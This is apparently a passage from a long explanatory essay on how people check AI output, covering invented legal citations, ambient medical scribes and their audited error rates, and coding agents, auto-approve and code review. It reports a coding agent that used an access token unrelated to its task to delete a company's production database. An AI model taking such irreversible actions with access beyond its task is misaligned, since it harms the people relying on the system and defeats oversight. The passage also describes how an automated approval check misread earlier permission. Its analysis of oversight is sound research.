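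Charlotin's figures don't suggest that Castel's ruling had a quick effect. The first three quarters of 2026 account for 1,273 of his cases, more than all the years before 2026 combined, although the ruling had been famous since June 2023. The growth in AI use may have hidden a real improvement in checking, and Charlotin only started the database in 2025, so he may have missed many early cases. Cases declined during 2026 while courts grew stricter and models improved. Comparing lawyers, who can lose their licence, with people who represent themselves could help separate these two explanations, because better models should help both groups, while professional discipline should mainly affect lawyers. The published quarterly totals do not separate the two groups.

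Sanctions and disclosure rules also rely on people knowing when they are using AI. In November 2026 two senior High Court judges criticised an English crown prosecutor who had relied on a case that did not exist. According to the Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the reference came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Search engines now put such answers on the same page as links to real documents. A lawyer can therefore copy an invented case without opening a chatbot, and a rule requiring lawyers to declare AI use may not prompt a check. A rule requiring them to read every judgment they cite would apply wherever the citation came from.

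## Transcription moves from captions to medical records, 2018 to 2026

There is no database of what patients tell their doctors, so a conversation in a medical note can't be looked up like a case cited in a brief. Usually only the people in the room heard it, and after a few weeks the written record may be all that is left. Speech recognition spread first in uses where the words were easier to check. A wrong caption stays on the screen for a few seconds, and most viewers can hear what the speaker said, although deaf viewers, who need captions most, cannot. A doctor who dictates a letter knows what it should contain. By 2026 many doctors were using ambient scribes, which record a whole consultation and draft the note.

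### From garbled words to invented sentences

Older speech recognisers often replaced a word with one that sounded like it, and the result could be nonsense that a reader would notice. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of an ambient scribe in a Dutch-language heart clinic, gives two examples. The scribe turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a phrase meaning that the patient reported no fun. The scribe also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their cancer history to the cardiologist. That error is harder to spot because a doctor who had not been at the appointment might believe it.

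Speech recognisers that generate text can make believable errors even when nobody is speaking. OpenAI released Whisper, one of the most widely used, in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of speech data. Whisper produces a transcript piece by piece, basing each piece on the sound and the words already written. When the sound is faint or missing, the most likely next words may have nothing to do with the recording.

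Allison Koenecke and colleagues measured the problem in *Careless Whisper* (2024), using more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) summarises their finding that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and that 38% of these inventions were harmful in themselves, for instance by describing violence or implying a false authority. That comes to roughly 130 transcripts, about 50 of them harmful. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) adds that inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses. People with aphasia often pause to find a word, so Whisper was more likely to invent words for them, and many would also have found it harder to object.

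The chance that a transcript contains invented text grows with the length of the recording. If each clip has a 1% chance of producing invented text, a recording as long as 160 clips has an 80% chance of producing some. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that a University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings had found invented text in eight out of every ten Whisper transcripts he inspected. He had the recordings to compare them with, but a resident reading only the transcript of a council meeting could not have told which remarks were real.

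The same report described how Whisper had reached hospitals, although OpenAI advised against using it in high-risk settings. More than 30,000 clinicians were using a tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper and adapted to medical language. Nabla deleted the original audio to protect patients' data, so nobody could compare the transcript with what people had said.

These early rates are out of date, but a later version of Whisper than the one Koenecke tested still produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech, often in the style of subtitles. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three other recognisers wrote text for 25% to 29% of recordings that contained only noise, compared with 4.5% for the system the paper proposes. These figures are not error rates for medical visits, where somebody is usually talking. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues that reviewers can recognise and remove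 most of the text that Whisper invents during speech. That seems reasonable for a reviewer who has the audio or was in the room, but much less so for anyone who reads the record later.

### How a conversation becomes a record

With dictation, a doctor decides what to put in the note and the software only has to recognise the words. An ambient scribe also has to decide who said what, what matters and where it belongs. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns for this reason against assuming that evidence from older speech recognition applies to today's scribes. Errors can enter at any step:

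| Step | How an error can enter | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | The microphone misses an answer, or the patient points instead of speaking | The doctor or the patient, from memory |
| Transcript | The software mishears a drug, confuses two speakers or invents a sentence | Someone who replays the audio, if the clinic kept it |
| Draft note | The software leaves out a symptom, adds advice or turns a plan into a completed test | Someone who compares the draft with the transcript |
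| Sign-off | The doctor skims the draft or misremembers the visit | The patient, if they see the note |
| Later use | A colleague, a billing code or another AI summary repeats the error | Someone who asks the patient again or repeats the test |

A British GP writing in BJGP Life describes an error that clearly entered at the third step. The draft note recorded that the GP had told a patient to "continue their Prozac". Nobody had mentioned Prozac in the consultation, and it was not in the scribe's transcript, so a perfect speech recogniser would not have prevented the error. Checking the transcript would have exposed it, but reading a transcript of the whole conversation can take longer than writing a note.

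Some information never reaches the software because nobody says it aloud. A clinician quoted by TechTarget points out that doctors notice hesitation and body language. A doctor can include these when writing the note afterwards, but has to notice that they are missing when starting from a scribe's draft.

### Three scribes and 142 consultations

The most detailed independent audit of commercial scribes is *One note in three*, which Sebastian Fox and colleagues at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, published in August 2026. They gave three scribes the same 142 consultations: 57 recordings of British GPs with actors as patients, 45 simulated American clinic visits, and 40 consultations the researchers wrote themselves. One scribe wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565.

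An AI model checked every note twelve times, mostly looking for one kind of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 as important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of these using the full transcript, and a third model decided when they disagreed. Only 618 findings remained. Several searches could find the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

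At least one surviving error appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3%. The rates for the three scribes were 21%, 40% and 42%, but the researchers advise against ranking them, partly because two of the scribes processed audio and the third received a written transcript. The six largest groups of errors were these:

| Kind of error | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 111 | A patient's inaudible answer about allergies became a definite allergy to aspirin |
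| Invented name or sex | 93 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Working diagnosis left out | 53 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the advice that followed from it |
| Invented dates | 44 | "Yesterday" became a particular day in August 2026 |
| Examinations that did not happen | 42 | The history a patient gave by telephone became the findings of a physical examination |
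| Plans recorded as done | 32 | A heart tracing that the patient still had to book became one performed that day |

The aspirin error came from a consultation about chest pain. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. During one call, the doctor said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but could not. The note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash. This matters to later readers because doctors give more weight to what a colleague saw than to what a patient reported. The 42 findings came from ten consultations, and the researchers did not know how many of the 142 consultations were remote, so the audit gives no rate for this error.

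These consultations involved no real patients, and real consultations are longer and messier. The scribes also had no patient record. In a hospital, the record would usually supply the patient's name and sex, and a scribe would have the date of the visit. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The recordings of British GPs had the highest error rate, 43.4%, so the researchers' own scenarios, some with deliberate traps, did not inflate the total.

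### What counts as an error

The researchers then had the reviewing model judge 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, under two different instructions, keeping everything else the same. The strict instruction told the model to reject a possible error if the note was at all defensible, or when in doubt. The lenient one told it to confirm any possible error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note went into the record, even a minor or arguable one. The model confirmed 121 possible errors (9.3%) under the strict instruction and 1,023 (79.0%) under the lenient one, including all 121 it had confirmed under the strict one.

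The gap is so large because most of the candidate errors were matters of judgment, such as whether a note should have mentioned a minor symptom or put a sentence under another heading. The full strict panel confirmed 4.3% of the candidate errors about misplaced text, while the lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%. A wrong dose can be checked against the transcript, so even a hostile reviewer tends to confirm it. The choice of model mattered too. Under the same strict instruction, one developer's model found errors in 28% of the notes and the other's in 55%.

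Scribe companies' published error rates are just as sensitive to definitions. *One note in three* cites one company whose researchers stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences as errors, which lowered the share of notes with a flagged error from 35.2% to 9.1%. The rates also depend on whether errors are counted per note or per sentence. In another company's study, doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes. If errors were spread evenly, a 25-sentence note would have a 31% chance of containing at least one, so this rate and the first company's 35.2% could come from equally accurate software.

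When a hospital is deciding whether a scribe is worth using, the error rate and the loss in the value formula have to refer to the same errors. Multiplying the lenient rate by the harm from a wrong drug would overstate the loss, because that rate includes errors as minor as a misplaced sentence. Using the strict rate would understate it by leaving out errors that doctors want corrected. Two clinicians, one of whom co-wrote the audit, reviewed small samples without knowing the panel's decisions. They upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed findings in the samples, but also judged all 13 rejected candidates to be genuine errors. Their standard therefore seems closer to the lenient one, unless they were inclined to agree with anything flagged.

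### Comparisons with notes that people write

Doctors' own notes contain errors too, but the audit had none to compare with the scribes'. In a study by Reddy and colleagues, 11 scribes and 18 people wrote notes on the same five standardised primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing whether a person or a scribe had written them. The human notes scored higher on every measure. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, single out thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. But in practice a doctor is supposed to correct the scribe's draft, and the corrected draft might be better than both the original draft and a note written by a person. People who know their notes will be graded may also take more care than a doctor at the end of a long clinic.

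*One note in three* cites a scribe company's own comparison, which found hallucinations in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. The physicians' rate is oddly high, and the reviewers may have counted things the doctor knew but nobody had said aloud. If so, some of the scribe's "hallucinations" may also be harmless, though the scribe didn't have the doctor's knowledge.

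### Time and burnout

Scribes are popular because doctors spend so much time on records. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that American physicians spend about two hours on electronic records for every hour with patients, and that burned-out doctors report making more medical errors. A scribe that relieved burnout might therefore prevent some errors while introducing others.

A randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working (HealthDay, 2025). *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, the trial's report, concludes that Nabla reduced the time doctors spent on notes but makes no such claim for DAX. Both scribes may have eased burnout and exhaustion, but these were secondary outcomes that the researchers want larger trials to confirm. The doctors knew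 whether they had a scribe, so some of the relief may reflect their expectations. They also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies came up "occasionally", and there was one mild adverse event.

A larger, non-randomised study compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes at five American academic centres with about 6,770 who did not. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adopters saved 16 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. RheumNow adds that clinicians who used a scribe for more than half their visits saved about three times as much documentation time, but only 32% used one that often. The time adopters spent on records outside working hours did not change significantly.

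These savings leave little time for more careful checking. If a doctor sees 20 patients in eight hours, saving 16 minutes amounts to 48 seconds per patient. That already accounts for whatever checking the doctors were doing, so reading each note for another 48 seconds would erase the saving. Doctors might still prefer the scribe because it lets them look at the patient instead of a keyboard, which is the benefit that the cardiologists who received the advice about chemotherapy noticed first.

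### Whether doctors check before they sign

No published study appears to have directly measured how many of a scribe's errors doctors catch before signing, or whether they catch fewer as they get used to the scribe. *One note in three* counted errors in drafts and names such a study as the obvious next step. The nearest evidence comes from the simulation in which primary care physicians sent at least a third of the faulty AI replies to patients unedited, and the dictation study in which doctors removed about half of the serious errors that transcriptionists left.

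*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot in which 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for two months in 2024. The physicians assessed 356 of the notes it drafted for them. They found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%, and judged that 5.3% contained an error that could do serious harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one such draft a day. One draft in the pilot wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

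The scribe's supplier had editing data for 960 notes from the pilot. The physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, though individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. If those notes had contained dangerous errors as often as the drafts the physicians assessed, about one note in 127 would have entered the record with such an error and no edits. The true figure could be lower if physicians left those notes alone because they were correct, or higher if they edited other notes but missed errors such as a wrong dose.

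The best evidence on whether editing declines comes from a European health system. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* compares notes from users' first two months with later ones. The median editing time for edited notes went from 84.0 to 84.5 seconds, and the share of notes with no recorded edits went from 42.4% to 41.2%. These figures should have changed more if growing trust had led clinicians to stop correcting drafts.

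But they don't rule out a decline in checking. The logs look the same whether a doctor read an unedited note closely or nobody read it. Any decline could also have come early, and an average over two months would hide a change in the first week. In the 1993 flight simulator experiment, people with a steady automatic system were already monitoring it worse after the first ten minutes.

Editing may also be a poor measure of safety. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a simulation in which an AI system interviewed patients and drafted notes for physicians to approve. The physicians edited many of the notes, often to shorten them, but independent raters found no significant improvement in the quality of care in the edited versions. *KnowBench* (2026), which measures how much of an AI draft clinicians keep, warns that they also keep text from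 earlier notes that they did not write and do not always read.

When clinicians do look for errors, they may not find many. *One note in three* cites a study by a scribe company in which clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged 24.4% of the same notes. Either the clinicians missed many errors or the software flagged things that didn't matter. Missing facts are especially hard for both people and software to spot. In a companion study by Composo, the more cautious of two purpose-built checkers caught 24.6% of notes with an important fact missing and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound ones. The other caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

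### Errors that patients found

Patients who read their medical records find some of the errors that doctors have signed. Healthwatch, England's patient watchdog, published *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* in July 2026 in response to complaints that scribes were putting mistakes into records. It collected 44 accounts from the public and commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults. Several people had noticed errors that a health professional had missed, while one had found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. These people chose to come forward, so their accounts can't show how common the errors are. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians do.

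In one of these accounts, reported by The Next Web, the scribe dropped the word "null" from a patient's test result of "null demyelination", which means no sign of the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. As a result, her summary listed demyelination, and nothing about the sentence looked wrong. She worked in health care, recognised the mistake and asked for a correction, which she eventually got. She told Healthwatch that the experience was traumatising and that staff had called the error a typo.

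Sorin and Klang describe how an error can spread after a doctor signs the note. The next doctor may copy it into a new note. It may also be summarised in a referral letter, or treated as fact in billing or by another AI tool. Each copy makes the error look better supported, because it now appears in several documents. The false diabetes diagnosis in London had led to an invitation to eye screening before a nurse questioned it. Sorin and Klang want researchers to follow errors from the visit through later notes, prescriptions and referrals, and to record whether anyone corrected them.

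Patients can help check a note only if they know that an AI scribe wrote it. In Healthwatch's poll, nearly 90% of those with an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used, though in many cases the doctor may not have used one. Some patients also find it hard to dispute a note. One person with a communication disability found that the AI notes did not match what they had meant to say, and felt that GPs were unwilling to take account of their needs.

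The public seems to distinguish between uses that tolerate errors and uses that do not. Of those polled, 48% were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, compared with 28% for a discussion of mental health and 23% for one about domestic abuse. More people were comfortable with scribes that transcribe and summarise (45%) than with scribes that write letters after appointments (37%). Some 69% would be more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking the scribe's work.

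### How Britain classifies scribes

British regulation of scribes also relies on a clinician's review. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance that the UK's medical device regulator issued on 29 July, says that a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to review. Nor is a scribe that drafts a discharge letter or suggests clinical codes for conditions named in the conversation. The regulator regards these as administrative tasks. A scribe that suggests a diagnosis is a medical device, and so is one that saves its notes without review and orders tests on its own.

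A maker's claims about a product can matter more than what the product does. In the guidance's example of two scribes with identical functions, the one that its maker advertises as guiding diagnosis and improving patients' outcomes is a medical device, and the other is not. The RCP, a professional body for British physicians, objected that this could lead to different rules for similar technology, and argued that a summary that informs a diagnosis supports a medical decision "in all but name". Doctors quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* complained that the ruling relies on them to judge the accuracy of products that nobody has trained them to assess.

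The regulator's position assumes that doctors catch the errors that matter, and nobody has measured how often they do. The case for it is that doctors have always been responsible for what they sign, that a typing tool does not become dangerous because it is in a hospital, and that testing every scribe as a medical device would delay something many doctors find useful. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital managers, says that users must review a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for patient care. It lists automation bias among the risks to consider, but doesn't set a time for reviewing a note or a share of errors that reviewers should catch.

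According to the letter, scribes will go on to order medicines and tests. A software update could add that ability, and doctors would then approve prescriptions on the same screen they use to approve notes, perhaps just as quickly. The regulator has told manufacturers to reconsider whether the rules apply each time they change a product, and NHS England wants hospitals to have a process for reviewing such changes, but neither requirement covers what the doctor does at the screen.

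If checking did get worse, the authorities might be slow to find out. The regulator received five reports about scribes in 12 months, according to figures cited by Patient Safety Learning, and experts think the number is low because health care providers didn't know about the reporting system or were too busy to use it. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) says there are no public malpractice cases about scribes in the United States, although a doctor and lawyer quoted there cautions that this doesn't mean there are none. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, has opened an inquiry into how scribes may contribute to patient harm in hospitals. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* gives summer 2027 as the expected date of the report, about a year after the health service began its national programme to help hospitals adopt scribes.

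## Coding assistants move from suggestions to live systems, 2021 to 2026

Programming is one of the easier jobs to give to a tool that makes mistakes, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of what AI agents did through the company's public API, the connection that customers' own programs use. It notes that people can catch an agent's mistakes more easily in software than in law, medicine or finance.

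Programmers already had several checks, because people make mistakes too. A compiler, which translates code into instructions for the computer, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Tests run the program on examples with known answers. A colleague can read a proposed change, called a pull request, before the team adds it to the main code. Version control keeps every earlier version, so the team can restore one if the current program is broken. In the value formula, the first three checks raise the catch rate and version control lowers the loss.

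Some mistakes get past the compiler, the tests and the reviewer. Suppose a college wants a function that adds a student's name and age to its database, and an AI tool writes one that pastes the name straight into a database command. The code compiles, and a test with "Maria, 20" succeeds. But someone who enters a command instead of a name may be able to read or delete the college's records, a flaw known as SQL injection. A test will reveal the flaw only if it includes a hostile name, and if the AI tool also wrote the tests, it may have left that case out. A reviewer who knows about SQL injection could spot it in seconds, but might miss it among forty other changes. After an attack, the college can restore the old code from version control, but the attacker will still have any records they copied.

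Version control also doesn't protect the data in a live database. If a program deletes customers' bookings, the company needs a separate backup to restore them. A command to a running system takes effect immediately, whereas a pull request can wait until somebody has read it.

### From finishing lines to running commands

GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, was one of the first widely used AI coding assistants. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes it as suggesting code and entire functions while the programmer typed. The programmer saw each suggestion before accepting it. By early 2025, editors such as Cursor included agents that could search a project, change its files and run commands. Agents soon opened pull requests themselves. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites a count of more than 400,000 pull requests opened by OpenAI's Codex agent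 on the code-sharing site GitHub within two months of the agent's release.

Agents then took on more of the running of software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share devoted to deploying, configuring or monitoring software rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. An agent that is good at one of these jobs may be bad at another. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded at monitoring about three times as often as at writing code to run models.

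In the same sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message led to an average of about ten actions. This division of labour suits a task such as writing a function, where the user can judge the result afterwards. It is riskier on a live system, because a user who asks an agent to fix a login problem may not know that the agent is about to delete something.

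### An early experiment on security

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an assistant made people's code less secure. The researchers gave 47 people up to two hours to solve short problems that invited common security mistakes, including the student database problem. Thirty-three had an assistant based on an early OpenAI model, also called Codex, and 14 had no assistant, but everyone could search the web.

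On four of the five problems analysed, the people with the assistant wrote insecure code more often. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure, even though the instructions had described the problems as security-related. People who gave the assistant clear instructions or asked it for small helper functions got more secure code, while feeding its earlier output back to it could repeat or magnify a flaw.

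That model is long obsolete, most of the participants were students, and the comparison group had only 14 people. The size of the effect was uncertain even at the time. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people who wrote C code with an assistant made only 10% more security mistakes than people without one. Later models may write much safer code, but users still can't tell that a program is secure just because it works.

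### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed at a business software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, output per engineer had roughly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

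Each reviewer now handled about twice as many pull requests. If reviewers spent no more hours reviewing than before, they had about half as long for each one. The additional pull requests were also larger. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

Yet developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and fixes after merging stayed flat too. The automated reviewers may have made up for the hurried human ones, or the AI may have written code that needed less correction. The figures could also omit some errors, because developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault, and a broken button is easier to notice than a security flaw. Since output doubled, a flat rate still means about twice as many reversals per engineer.

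Human review also seems limited outside this company. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites Duma and colleagues, who found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. Somebody may have read some of those without leaving a comment, especially in one-person projects. The paper also cites Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers changed agents' code less often than human-written code, but the changes to agents' code were more often corrections.

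*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used an automated tool to compare code before and after 1,210 bug fixes that agents had written and projects had accepted. Most of the new problems made the code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe. The study compared five agents with one another, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studies disagree on whether AI-written pull requests are larger or smaller than people's and whether projects accept them more often.

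### Developers who thought they were faster

Developers can misjudge even how much time an AI tool saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They put forward 246 real tasks, and the researchers in effect flipped a coin to decide whether AI could be used on each one.

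Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

These developers used the tools of early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. Their misjudgement may persist with newer tools. They overestimated the benefit, b in the value formula, and would therefore have tolerated more errors than the actual benefit justified. The trial did not test whether they also overestimated how many of the tool's errors they caught. But they misjudged their speed even though they could time their tasks with a clock, and programmers have no comparable way to measure the errors they miss.

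METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. Those ten took 18% less time with AI and the 47 newcomers took 4% less, but the margins of error for both results include a slowdown of up to 9%. METR (2026) considers the figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One participant did none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

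METR believes that developers were gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, and that the new trial probably understates the gain. The developers and tasks that would have shown the largest gains were the most likely to be missing from the trial. A company comparing errors in work done with and without AI would have a similar problem if its developers refused to work without it.

### Approving less and interrupting more

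Claude Code users could turn on auto-approve, which let the agent act without asking them to approve each command. In Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, where a turn is the work it does in response to one message. More experienced users stopped it in around 9%. These figures could mean that people stop checking once they get used to the tool. Anthropic favours another explanation, that people stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. The company advises against laws requiring a person to approve every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer.

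The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for selective supervision than it first appears. Of the interruptions Anthropic classified, only 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. If the 32% share applies at every level of experience, corrective interruptions rose only from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which lead to more interruptions anyway. Those who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start than those who left after ten.

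The extra interruptions could have come mainly from sessions with some manual approval, rather than from those with auto-approve. More than half of experienced users' sessions still involved some manual approval.

*SWE-chat* (2026) is a collection of real coding sessions compiled outside the company. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but after about 46% of their prompts they corrected it or objected once it had finished. Most of the supervision therefore happened after the work was done. At that point users can still have the agent rewrite a bad function, but they can no longer stop it from deleting a database.

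Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic classified nearly a million actions that agents took through its public API, and 0.8% appeared impossible to undo. That is still about 8,000 actions, some of which may have been tests. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where following every step is hardest.

### Whether approval was worth much

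Giving up manual approval matters less if people were approving nearly everything. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, and an earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands.

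Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command is better evidence. Its paid testers refused the command about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain this decline, but testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve them from the start. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

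Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This fits the idea of selective supervision, since a plan is easier to understand than a long command and a good place to catch a misunderstanding. But a user may also reject a sound plan after thinking of a better feature.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version also had a permanent rule that let some commands run without a permission request. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. A rule that someone writes during a harmless experiment can still apply when the work moves to a live system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

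To tell whether users are checking less or just more selectively, researchers would need to know which harmful actions they failed to stop. Researchers could follow the same users over time, on similar tasks, and measure what share of an agent's harmful actions each user stopped before they took effect. If users are becoming more selective, they should interrupt risky actions more than safe ones, and that share should hold steady or rise. If they are checking less, the share should fall, especially for mistakes that give no visible sign.

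Anthropic has published something close to this for auto mode, its automated check. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. With auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. Users had chosen their own settings, so differences in the work may explain part of the gap. The figures also don't separate new users from experienced ones.

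The automated check also let through about nine of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions (17%) in an earlier test. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent evidence of how well it resists attacks.

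### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the AI agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers relied on. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

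The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate testing environment. When a login failed to match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do this, it used an access token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The volume contained the production database, and a single command wiped it in nine seconds.

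Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation fits the events, although a language model's account of its own actions is not a log of what caused them. The project had written safety rules for the agent, but written rules can't block a command the way a missing permission can.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make this option obvious. A token limited to staging would have kept the agent away from the live data. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* also criticises PocketOS for how it stored the token.

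Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions through its API were immediate and permanent. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee explains that the 48-hour window does not apply to the API. Railway had built the API for scripts that engineers write in advance. When agents began choosing commands as they worked, the API still deleted volumes immediately and permanently.

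Crane wrote that Railway kept PocketOS's backups in the same volume as its data, so the deletion erased both, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

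It recovered the data soon afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps additional backups elsewhere in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. The loss was smaller than Crane first thought, but the rental firms had already spent that Saturday without their records.

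A permission request might not have prevented the deletion. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, and nothing in it showed that the volume held live data. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make the consequences clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests show whether an action can be undone. It adds that agents tend to look for another way to do the same thing when a user refuses a command, so users also need a way to rule out a whole approach.

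The token and the API had probably worked without trouble for some time, and people can mistake a lack of harm for proof of safety, as they did with the shuttle's damaged rings. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced that API deletions would also be reversible for 48 hours. This gives people two days to notice and reverse the same kind of mistake, though it doesn't make any agent more accurate.

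### Surveys of outages

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports that 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders surveyed said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, which ran the survey, sells debugging tools, so it benefits if managers worry about bugs. The leaders all worked at large British or American companies that develop critical software, where a small mistake is more likely to cause an outage.

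The 81% also isn't an error rate, because a company with one outage in 10,000 changes counts the same as a company with an outage every week. And if AI writes 90% of a company's code, about 90% of the outages caused by faulty code will be linked to AI even if people make mistakes at the same rate. Outages per thousand changes, counted separately for AI-written and human-written code, would be more useful, provided the two kinds of code did similar jobs.

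### Aircraft and medical devices

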